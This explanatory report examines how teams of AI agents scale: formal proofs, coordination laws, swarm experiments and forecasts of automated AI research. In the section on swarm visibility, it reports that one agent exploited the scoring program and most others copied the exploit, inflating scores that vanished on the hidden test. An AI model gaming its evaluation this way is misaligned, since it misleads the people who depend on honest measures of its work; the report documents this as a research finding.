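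The agents also had a known proof to follow, a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, according to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026). Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result is excellent evidence that agents can finish a project far longer than a single run, but much weaker evidence that they can solve a harder problem.

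Two months later, Anthropic repeated the project with a much larger team. Martin describes a run that was about nine times as fast:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about one-seventh as long |
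| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional directions from a researcher | a lead agent and a shared database, with no human direction |
| Help from the first run | none | 47 proved lemmas |

The 1,000 agents also received the definitions they needed and a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones). Much of the work of dividing the task was therefore done before they started. As in the first run, Lean's tools checked the proofs, and a grader checked each one that the agents submitted.

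The second team's ninefold gain came from writing tokens about three times as fast as the first team and needing only about a third as many. Having more agents could explain the faster writing, but so could a faster model. The saving in tokens could come from the better model, the 47 lemmas, the ready-made milestones or the new organization. All of these changed along with the size of the team, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The first model might have succeeded with the second run's help, and a few dozen Fable 5.2 agents might have been nearly as fast as 1,000.

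### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a better test of difficulty because the agents had no published proof to follow. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, and the proof shows that smooth solutions can break down. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), up to 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote the proof in Lean.

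Lean could confirm each step of a proof, but it couldn't be used to determine which approach would lead to one. To search for an approach, OpenAI had separate groups of agents follow different lines of reasoning, and its researchers carried useful ideas between groups. One of them, Dan Roberts, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". Because researchers did some of the coordination, the result doesn't show that 10,000 agents could have organized the search by themselves.

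The agents also ran an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. Because OpenAI combined a stronger model, a huge team and human help, this result doesn't show how much each contributed either. Noam Brown's low estimate of how much coordination contributes suggests that the model mattered most. At full size, the team put in up to 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about 100 years. OpenAI therefore can't directly compare the team with a single agent given the same total time, but it could compare smaller teams or run the same team with a weaker model.

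Google (2026) reports that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its faster, cheaper models, solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The agents criticized and improved each other's work for hours or days. One result, a proof of Knuth's Cycles Conjecture more than 40 pages long, passed a check in Lean. These results are somewhat encouraging for firms that use cheaper models, but without a run by one Gemini agent working for just as long, they can't tell how many of the seven problems needed a team.

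## What limits the number of agents that can usefully work at once?

The 1,000 agents that redid the Fermat proof finished far sooner than the dozens that wrote the first one, but adding more agents won't necessarily save more time. Computer engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1960s, because a program rarely runs twenty times as fast on twenty processors as on one. Two of their formulas also help explain the limits on agent teams.

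### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. One hour is serial work, such as deciding how to divide the job, and any number of agents can share the other nine. Twenty agents then need 1 + 9/20 = 1.45 hours, so they are 6.9 times as fast as one. No team can finish in less than the serial hour, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. If p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, the speed-up from n agents is

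S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

As n grows, p/n shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). That limit is 20 if 95% of the work is parallel, but only 2 if half of it is. Early agents add more speed than later ones. If 10% of the work is serial, nine agents reach half of the maximum speed-up.

In the product of intelligence, coordination and parallel time, the speed-up from n agents is c(n) × n, where c(n) is their coordination efficiency. Amdahl's law therefore gives the team of twenty a coordination efficiency of only about 34%, even if its members never duplicate work or send a message.

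The limit depends on the job, though. If a 100-hour job also includes only one hour of planning, twenty agents finish it 16.8 times as fast as one, and the maximum speedup rises to 100 times. Large teams therefore make more sense for large jobs. Amdahl's law also matters little for separate attempts at one problem, since they can all start at once.

### Gunther's coordination term

Under Amdahl's law, each added agent speeds up the work by less but never slows it down, so the only reason to stop adding agents would be their cost. But the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

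Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, extended the formula to allow for this:

S(n) = n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1))

Here σ is the serial share, and κ is the overhead of keeping one agent consistent with one other agent. If κ is zero, the formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law. Each of the n agents has to stay consistent with n − 1 others, so the total overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

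The table uses invented values, σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.001:

| Agents | Speed-up, Amdahl's law | Speed-up, with Gunther's term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

The speed-up peaks at n = √((1 − σ)/κ), which is 30 agents here. A hundred agents are slower than ten, and a thousand are slower than one. The two formulas give nearly the same speed-up for up to ten agents, so an experiment on a small team can't show where the peak is.

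The best team size depends mostly on κ. Cutting κ to a tenth moves the peak to about 95 agents, with a speed-up of 8.4. Cutting σ to a tenth instead more than doubles the best speed-up, to 13.9, but leaves the peak at about 31 agents. A developer who wants hundreds of useful agents on one job therefore has to reduce how much the agents need to coordinate.

### A test with one to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, PNAS, November 2026) tested whether agents obey Amdahl's law. Teams of one to five identical agents did three programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analyzing simulated data and drawing an image in code. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

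Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten were independent and the other ten formed a chain. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. With five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 3.6 times for the most parallel version, 1.7 times for the mixed version and 1.2 times for the most serial version.

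In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each subtask to an agent in advance. The speed-ups came in the predicted order, but even on the most parallel version they were significantly below Amdahl's limit. Most of the shortfall came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini. On the most serial version, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

This supports Amdahl's law as an upper limit on speedup. The law is less useful as a forecast, because real teams fell short of the limit by different amounts. The researchers also knew p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, only because they had designed the subtasks, and a firm would have to guess it.

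In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and discussed them with each other. They were typically slower than a single agent, with a median speed-up of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned subtasks. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that teammates had written, or started a subtask before the work it depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams sent more messages and used more tokens without getting any faster.

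Assigning the work in advance had a different weakness. If one agent was slow, no other agent could take over its subtasks. In each round of work, the slowest agent in these teams took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than the average agent, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own work. This extra delay is a much smaller problem than 15 more failed tests.

But the researchers assigned the work themselves, so assigning it took none of the system's time. A real orchestrator would spend time on this while its workers waited, which would increase the serial share.

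Mieczkowski and colleagues leave Gunther's formula to future work, and five agents would be too few to test it well. But Amdahl's law can't produce a speed-up below 1, so something else must also have slowed the self-organizing teams, probably their extra messages and conflicting edits.

Sharing files can also make agents wait for one another, even when little of the job itself is serial. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of a post by Cursor, 20 agents that had to lock shared files before changing them did only as much work as two or three. In Amdahl's formula, that corresponds to a serial share of 30 to 47%.

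### Networks of dependent steps

Amdahl's law assumes that work is either completely serial or completely divisible. In most real jobs, the number of steps that agents could start at a given time changes as the job goes on. Chai's simulated networks of dependent steps include this variation.

A typical task in the simulations has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step varies a result from the layer above, and nearly half of the steps also merge in other earlier results. Steps take longer in deeper layers, from one unit of time at the top to ten at the bottom. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, each agent works through the steps open to it. When an agent has none left, a coordinator starts a fresh agent on a step waiting elsewhere in the network.

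With these settings, the whole network contains roughly 3,000 units of work, but a chain from top to bottom takes about 94 units, and its steps must happen in order. Even an unlimited number of agents could therefore finish the network only about 33 times as fast as one agent.

Most of a large team would also run out of work before the end. With the same settings, the widest layer has nearly 90 steps and the deepest has three or four, so a team of 50 could be fully busy in the upper layers but almost entirely idle in the deepest layer, where the best results tend to be.

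### Which kinds of reasoning get shorter

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) prove limits of this kind for a simplified mathematical model of language models in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. The agents divide a long input equally and send each other one-token messages. The researchers count the total work, the number of messages and the longest chain of steps, which represents elapsed time.

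Their most general result is that dividing a problem never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor, because a single agent can always act as each member of the team in turn and reach the same answer in about as many steps. This supports the view that teams add time, but the single agent has to keep in its context everything the members held separately, and real models do that badly.

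How much time a team saves depends on the kind of reasoning. In this table, N is the length of the input, w is the number of agents and k is the number of facts in a chain:

| Kind of reasoning | Example | Elapsed time grows with | Messages grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | looking up one entry in a long list | neither N nor w | neither N nor w |
| State tracking | working out where the pieces are after a series of chess moves | N/w + log w | w |
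| Multi-hop | finding the friend of someone's boss | k | k |

**Recall** needs almost no communication. Each agent searches its own part of the list, and the one that finds the entry reports it. The team can handle a list too long for one context window, but it isn't faster than a single agent in this model, because both can find the entry in a fixed number of steps.

**State tracking** takes fewer steps when agents split the work. Suppose ten agents track 1,000 chess moves. Each agent works out the combined effect of its 100 moves, then the agents merge their results in pairs over four rounds. This takes about 104 steps instead of 1,000, but the number of messages rises with the number of agents.

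**Multi-hop reasoning** requires agents to exchange messages, but adding agents doesn't make it faster, because no agent can look up the friend until another has found the boss. In the researchers' method, every agent also receives every question, so total work rises with team size while elapsed time stays the same. The planning tasks on which Kim and Liu's teams did so badly had a similar chain of steps.

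Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a team limited to a fixed number of messages can't save more and more time as inputs get longer. If a fixed number of messages is enough, a single agent could already have solved the problem in a fixed time. So for some tasks, agents must communicate to go faster, even when they are well organized.

Coordination can still require little communication. In state tracking, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents, much more slowly than the squared growth in Gunther's formula, so these proofs don't imply that every large team eventually slows down. The proofs also cover worst cases, although experiments with real language models closely matched them.

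### When agents build on each other's work

Tasks that depend on each other are harder for agents than these models imply, because agents have to notice the dependencies themselves. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which the team could merge.

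As teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their changes into the game. The decline was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet and 980 with Opus but completed few of them, often because agents gave up when a change conflicted with a teammate's.

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by staying in their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model, worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. The limit on team size therefore changed within a few model releases, but it didn't simply rise with general ability, as the difference between Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 shows.

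All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and their interfaces were confusing. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one agent chief executive, hardly helped. The merge rates are good evidence about coordination, but they don't show that 80 agents made a better game than ten agents or one.

Identical agents can also get in each other's way without sharing any code. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. One such program might have done no harm, but in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

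Teams can also fail when the information they need is scattered among the agents. With most models, teams usually failed Anthropic's four-agent decision test. Members either never mentioned the deciding fact or didn't insist on it once the others seemed to agree, as researchers have also found in human groups.

Trusting teammates more wouldn't solve this. Anthropic also had an agent make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that accepted every report would do better on the decision test but worse when a scout lied. Each extra teammate is another source that an agent has to judge, and neither Amdahl's nor Gunther's formula measures that work directly.

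### One writer with several advisers

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has partly changed its mind about teams of agents. In the 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, the company's Walden Yan argued that agents working in parallel make many small decisions that the others don't see. One agent might treat an empty form as an error while another treats it as a valid answer. Each part works alone, but the combined product is fragile. Yan therefore advised developers to share as much context as possible between agents, and advised most of them not to build teams at all.

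Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that some teams of agents now work, as long as "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes while others advise it. In the most successful arrangement, a second agent reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe.

The reviewer works best if it knows nothing about how the first agent reached its solution, which seems to contradict Yan's earlier advice to share context. Yan explains that the first agent has spent hours filling its context window, while the reviewer starts with an empty one and has to work out what the code does by reading it. The reviewer can also question an instruction that the first agent accepted, such as a user's request for something insecure.

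In Cognition's other arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and can ask a stronger one for help, which is close to what the firm with the cheap model would want. This didn't work well enough with Cognition's own SWE-1.5 as the writer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser, because the weaker model was bad at choosing when to ask and what to ask about. It worked much better when both were leading models with different strengths. Yan thinks training can fix the weaker model's problem.

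Devin can now also manage other copies of itself, assigning each one part of a larger job. At first the managers gave overly detailed instructions for code they had little information about, and wrote as if the other copies could see the same context. The copies didn't pass on discoveries that should have changed each other's work. Yan calls teams without a clear structure "mostly a distraction" and says the remaining problems all involve communication.

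These are a vendor's reports on its own product, without controlled comparisons or false-alarm rates for the reviewer. Keeping a single writer makes the writing serial, which by Amdahl's law severely limits how much time a team can save, but the reports suggest that the advisers still improve the result.

Yan also doubts that we can learn much about ordinary software from the famous large projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that shared one codebase, but they had a simple way to check whether the compiler worked, which most software lacks.

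### Too much information from teammates

Sharing everything with every agent can make a team worse. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026), 32 programming agents worked on a difficult optimization problem. In some runs every agent could see all the others' programs and scores, while in others each agent saw those of only three or six teammates.

Agents that saw everything copied the best program available. More than half of the team was soon working on versions of one program, and this happened about twice as fast as in the teams with limited visibility. That program had only a small lead when the team settled on it, so a little early luck may have decided the direction of the search. The team then stopped improving on the hidden test.

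Agents also copy each other's bad ideas. When one agent found a way to exploit the scoring program they could use while working, nearly all the others copied it, and more than 90% of the late gains disappeared on the hidden test. This happened in all four runs with full visibility. Limited visibility prevented it in 12 of 13 runs. After the teams with full visibility had stalled, teams with limited visibility gained 5 to 16 times as much as they did on the hidden test.

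Each arrangement had only three or four runs, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a smaller experiment with another model and problem had a similar result. The finding is compatible with the success of Park and colleagues' teams, which also shared everything. Those teams had at most five members, and their rules required each agent to keep some variation of its own.

Limited visibility should also reduce Gunther's term. If each agent keeps up with only six others, however large the team gets, the last term in the formula becomes 6κn. With the same invented values as before, 100 agents would then be 8.7 times as fast as one instead of 4.8 times. Adding agents would never make the team slower, but the speed-up would level off at about 9.4 times.

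### Better organization

The limit can vary even when the model stays the same. Cursor's old and new swarms used the same models to rebuild SQLite, but the new one had far fewer conflicting edits. Lin reports that 1,173 agents edited a single file in the old swarm's run with Grok 4.5, causing 7,771 conflicts in that file. The most contested file in the new swarm had 47 conflicts.

Most of the changes reduced how much the agents had to agree on. Planners now make sure agents working on different parts of the project don't decide the same question, and record their decisions in shared documents. When two edits conflict, a neutral agent resolves the conflict, so the workers don't have to understand each other's changes. When a file gets too large, the system blocks further edits until another agent has split it up.

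Counting changes or lines of code can overstate how much extra agents contribute. The old swarm made 68,000 changes in its first two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, but much of that was agents undoing and redoing each other's work. With Fable 5 as the planner, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908.

### Training agents to work together

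People designed all of Cursor's fixes. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that developers would increasingly replace such designs with training. Claude Research had fixed roles, such as an agent for citations, and its instructions specified how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected models to learn these choices by trial and error, including not to start 50 agents for a simple question.

The argument is that an agent in the middle of a task knows more about how to divide it than a developer who wrote the instructions months earlier. Epoch AI acknowledged that teams bring large gains only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context, but believed that most economically important tasks can be split this way. It offered no measurement of how many can, and Cognition's experience with software is a reason to doubt that most can.

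Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was an early example of such training. Bhabra's *The swarm that designs itself* summarizes Moonshot's technical report from February 2026. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the orchestrator to divide tasks and create its own workers. The workers didn't learn during this training.

Moonshot measured how well the orchestrator used its workers by comparing total steps with critical steps, which are those on the longest chain. Suppose the orchestrator takes two steps and ten workers then take 20 steps each. The team takes 202 steps, but only 22 are critical, so the speed-up is about nine. If one worker needed 100 steps, the speed-up would fall below three, because the other nine would be waiting for it.

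The trained team finished 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for the single agent. According to Kimi, a team can have up to 100 workers. If all 100 were working, the speed-up matches what Amdahl's law gives for a job that is 21% serial. Ten perfectly coordinated agents would have been more than twice as fast as the trained team.

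Both comparisons are with a single agent, so they don't show how much the training added. An untrained orchestrator with the same workers might have achieved some of the same gains. The higher score may also come partly from using more tokens.

### Do models learn to organize themselves?

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, says that organizing work is another skill AI can learn. He had expected people to design teams of agents much as they design companies, but now says he was wrong. He sees this as a case of the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that learning with more computing power eventually beats rules people write by hand.

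Mollick's main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The company set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and changed their direction once. The agents exchanged ideas within their groups on their own, sending about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Mollick doubts that a human manager could have decided which messages mattered.

With 10,000 agents, that works out to about 270 messages each, or three an hour. A team of that size contains about 50 million possible pairs, so most pairs never exchanged a direct message. A very large team can therefore avoid the slowdown that grows with the square of team size in Gunther's formula, if most pairs of agents don't communicate.

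It's less clear that the agents worked this out for themselves. OpenAI created the groups. Mollick credits its programming agent, Codex, with passing the best ideas between them, but OpenAI's researchers have described doing this themselves. No one has reported how the same model would have done with 1,000 agents instead of 10,000, so the other 9,000 may have added a lot or very little. Ord's estimate implies a large gain for a company that can afford it, even after diminishing returns.

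In a more modest, everyday example from Mollick, Codex started three agents when asked to brainstorm ideas for an article. After Mollick described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen. Codex chose the number both times. Mollick didn't test whether thirteen agents produced better ideas than three.

*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes AI as still a "single-player" technology, in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. A company where 10,000 people each have a powerful AI just has 10,000 private accounts. According to Mollick, small groups at many companies have become 10 to 100 times more productive and are now in conflict with the legal, marketing and sales departments their work depends on.

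## Can more AI researchers stand in for better ones?

An AI company that automates its own research will have to choose between spending its computing power on running more copies of its current AI researcher and spending it on training a better one. The choice matters because of a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve the software that runs AI, the better software lets the company run more researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software again.

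In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that in most models this loop speeds up research mainly by increasing the number of researchers. If extra researchers add little, the loop depends on each generation of AI being better at research than the last. METR (2026) is interested in such models because it wants to know whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will grow even faster.

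### The growth equation

Most of these forecasts borrow an equation from the economics of growth. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, work on automated research has almost always used the version that economists call semi-endogenous:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology (for AI, how good the software is), and g is the growth rate of A. R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

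If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only ten times as fast, because 100^0.5 is 10.

The faster pace also doesn't last. If β is 0.5 too, then by the time the software is a hundred times better, new ideas are so much harder to find that the pace has fallen tenfold, back to where it started. To maintain the faster pace, the company has to keep adding researchers.

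Automation could supply more researchers. Suppose the company buys no more chips, but software that is twice as good lets it run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers, R, then grows in proportion to the quality of the software, A, so the pace of progress changes with A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

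Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends on the ratio λ/β, usually written r, and past progress gives some evidence about its value. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1, so the loop could accelerate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also treats the returns to research as crucial and offers new methods for estimating them. By contrast, Naam (2026) calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

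### What value should λ have?

Steady growth in the past is enough to estimate r but not λ. If software has grown 1.2 times as fast as research effort, r is 1.2, which fits either a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25 or a λ of 0.9 with a β of 0.75. The loop accelerates in both cases. But if automation suddenly gives the company a hundred times as many researchers, the pace rises about fourfold with a λ of 0.3 and 63-fold with a λ of 0.9.

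Forecasters therefore have to set λ partly by judgment. Tom Davidson's 2023 economic model of AI takeoff has a similar exponent, the "parallelization penalty", where a lower number means a heavier penalty. The forum comment *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* compares the model's results at 0.7 and 0.1. A hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress about 25-fold at 0.7 but only 1.6-fold at 0.1.

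With the model's best-guess settings, full automation arrived in 2040 when the exponent λ was 0.7 and about five years later when it was 0.1. With its aggressive settings, full automation arrived in 2027 at 0.7 and two years later at 0.1. These delays are small for such a large change in λ, probably because much of the progress before full automation comes from other sources, such as bigger training runs. The exponent should matter more after full automation, when the number of researchers can jump.

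Toby Ord's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 is more relevant because it concerns teams of agents. But his example has four agents, while an automated laboratory might have a million. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgment significantly affect the results of their 2025 model.

### A ceiling on parallel research

In the growth equation, rapid progress takes more researchers when λ is low, but enough researchers can always achieve it. At a λ of 0.1, a company could make progress ten times as fast with ten billion times as many researchers. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible and proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time.

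More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. A factory can make at least twice as many robots by doubling its workers, machines and materials, but a laboratory that does everything twice makes the same discovery twice. The second copy is almost worthless because everyone can already use the first.

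Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of extra engineers could double the robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI experiments have the same limit because each part of a training run depends on earlier computations. More chips let a company do more runs at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances make a single run shorter. Amdahl's law describes this limit for a single job.

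A company can't avoid this by trying everything at once, either. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a storage device large enough to hold them all would be so big that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of a company's research inputs and the amount of inputs its "parallelization technology" can handle. This technology includes anything that helps divide, coordinate and combine research, such as software for managing agent teams or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once.

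Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million equally good AI ones, and λ is 0.5. The standard equation predicts that progress would be about 32 times as fast. If the company can usefully coordinate only 10,000 researchers, progress would be only about 3.2 times as fast, and adding another million researchers would not help. Doubling the number it can coordinate would speed up progress by another 41%.

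What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | The standard prediction still holds |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research inputs | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

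An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out in a model with fixed inputs. It is hard to tell from history which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, past growth is little evidence of where the ceiling is.

Replacing human researchers with AI could also raise the ceiling, because new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. An automated laboratory could therefore speed up greatly at first and reach the ceiling only later, as the number of AI researchers kept growing.

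*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related argument about how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, and the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the next four times as good, and the one after that eight times as good. Progress is then faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on any given date. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can head toward infinity at a fixed date only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero, which is hard to achieve if training runs involve steps that must happen one after another.

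Trammell gives no estimate of the ceiling and says researchers have barely studied it. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents should mostly duplicate work or make the group harder to coordinate. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much investment in those tools can raise that limit.

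Progress on NanoGPT can slow down because extra agents are less useful or because the easy improvements have run out. Comparing groups of different sizes over the same fixed period helps separate these two causes. Researchers could also check whether NanoGPT's past improvements depend on each other. If most work independently, a large team could have found them all at once, but if many work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

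Chai's simulations of AI research suggest that such a ceiling might be low. Even an unlimited number of agents finished a typical network of experiments only about 33 times as fast as one agent. However, those agents did not get better at research as they worked.

### Better researchers and research taste

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes having more researchers from having better ones by dividing the effects of AI progress on research into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Greater efficiency is much like having more AI researchers, while greater capability lets AI do work that previously needed a human.

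In a simple case, research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI can do 90% of the tasks. With unlimited computing power, human researchers can spend all their time on the other 10%, so research speeds up at most tenfold. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. A more capable model can raise the limit by doing more of the tasks, but running more copies can't. The 2026 model assumes that AI never reaches 100%, whereas Forethought looks at what happens after full automation, so the two models partly address different questions.

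Economist Benjamin Jones makes a similar point about research in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, he finds that AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, may be one of the hardest things to replace with more AI researchers. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 2% of its ideas work. It will find about two improvements a month whether it has 100 AI researchers or 100,000 with the same taste. An AI whose ideas work 6% of the time would find about six improvements a month with the same chips.

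Researchers with better taste therefore make more progress from each experiment, while additional researchers mainly increase the number of experiments the company could run if it had the chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this to an extreme, arguing that when computing power is scarce, a company should run no AI researchers at all unless their ideas are better than those of the best humans.

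AI researchers with ordinary ideas are still useful for writing code and fixing bugs, and a company with 10,000 ideas can choose a better 100 to test than a company with 200 ideas can. But recognizing the better ideas before testing them also takes taste, and copies of one model will tend to favor the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

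The AI Futures Model is a forecasting model from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its forecasts for the period after AI has fully automated coding are highly sensitive to how quickly AI systems' experimental taste improves, according to *TasteVal* (2026), which compares that taste with human experts'. By then the company has as many AI programmers as it can use, so the speed of progress depends heavily on how well they choose experiments.

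The AI Futures Project considers a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. Under one set of parameters in the project's model, the benefit from taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *TasteVal* estimates a doubling every 4.6 points. Over a 23-point rise, the benefit would grow 32-fold at *TasteVal*'s rate, compared with about sevenfold at the model's.

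With the faster rate, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%. This is the best quantitative argument here that better researchers could drive rapid progress even if their number doesn't grow. But the 88% figure requires the measured trend to continue through the whole forecast, and it relies on assumptions about parts of research taste that *TasteVal* didn't measure.

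### OpenAI's tokens and experiments

Naam cites OpenAI figures showing a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher and a 1.6-fold rise in experiments. Taken at face value, they give a rough estimate of 0.1 for λ, since 124^0.1 is about 1.6. A hundredfold increase in AI researchers would then do very little.

But 124 exaggerates how much research effort grew, because almost any later level of use is a huge multiple when a company has barely started using agents. A chart that Willison reproduces from OpenAI's report shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents near zero through February 2026. Tunguz, an investor, puts it at $14 in late March. By mid-August it was more than $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

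The token count doesn't include the human researchers, who were also working throughout. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every one that humans did. If agents had started near zero and an hour of their time was worth as much as a human hour, total effort rose only about fourfold. A 1.6-fold increase in experiments would then imply a λ of about 0.33. If an agent-hour was worth half a human hour, λ would be about 0.5, which is within Ord's range.

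These calculations are rough because the figures may cover different periods and different groups of staff. They also credit agents with the whole increase in experiments. OpenAI says that in August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and that the rise was correlated with use of its Codex agent. But its available computing power had also grown significantly. If the extra computing power explains most of the increase, the agents' contribution was smaller and λ could be close to zero.

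Some evidence suggests that chips were the limit on OpenAI's research. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra-class models, and the computing power used for reinforcement-learning work on those models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increased use there offset about 85% of the drop, so they apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. Under those conditions, more AI researchers would mostly add to the experiments waiting, while researchers with better taste could still get more from each experiment.

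The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress. A researcher might use agents to design one careful experiment in place of five hasty ones, which would lower the count. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than measures such as the amount of code or the number of experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks. It still believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research.

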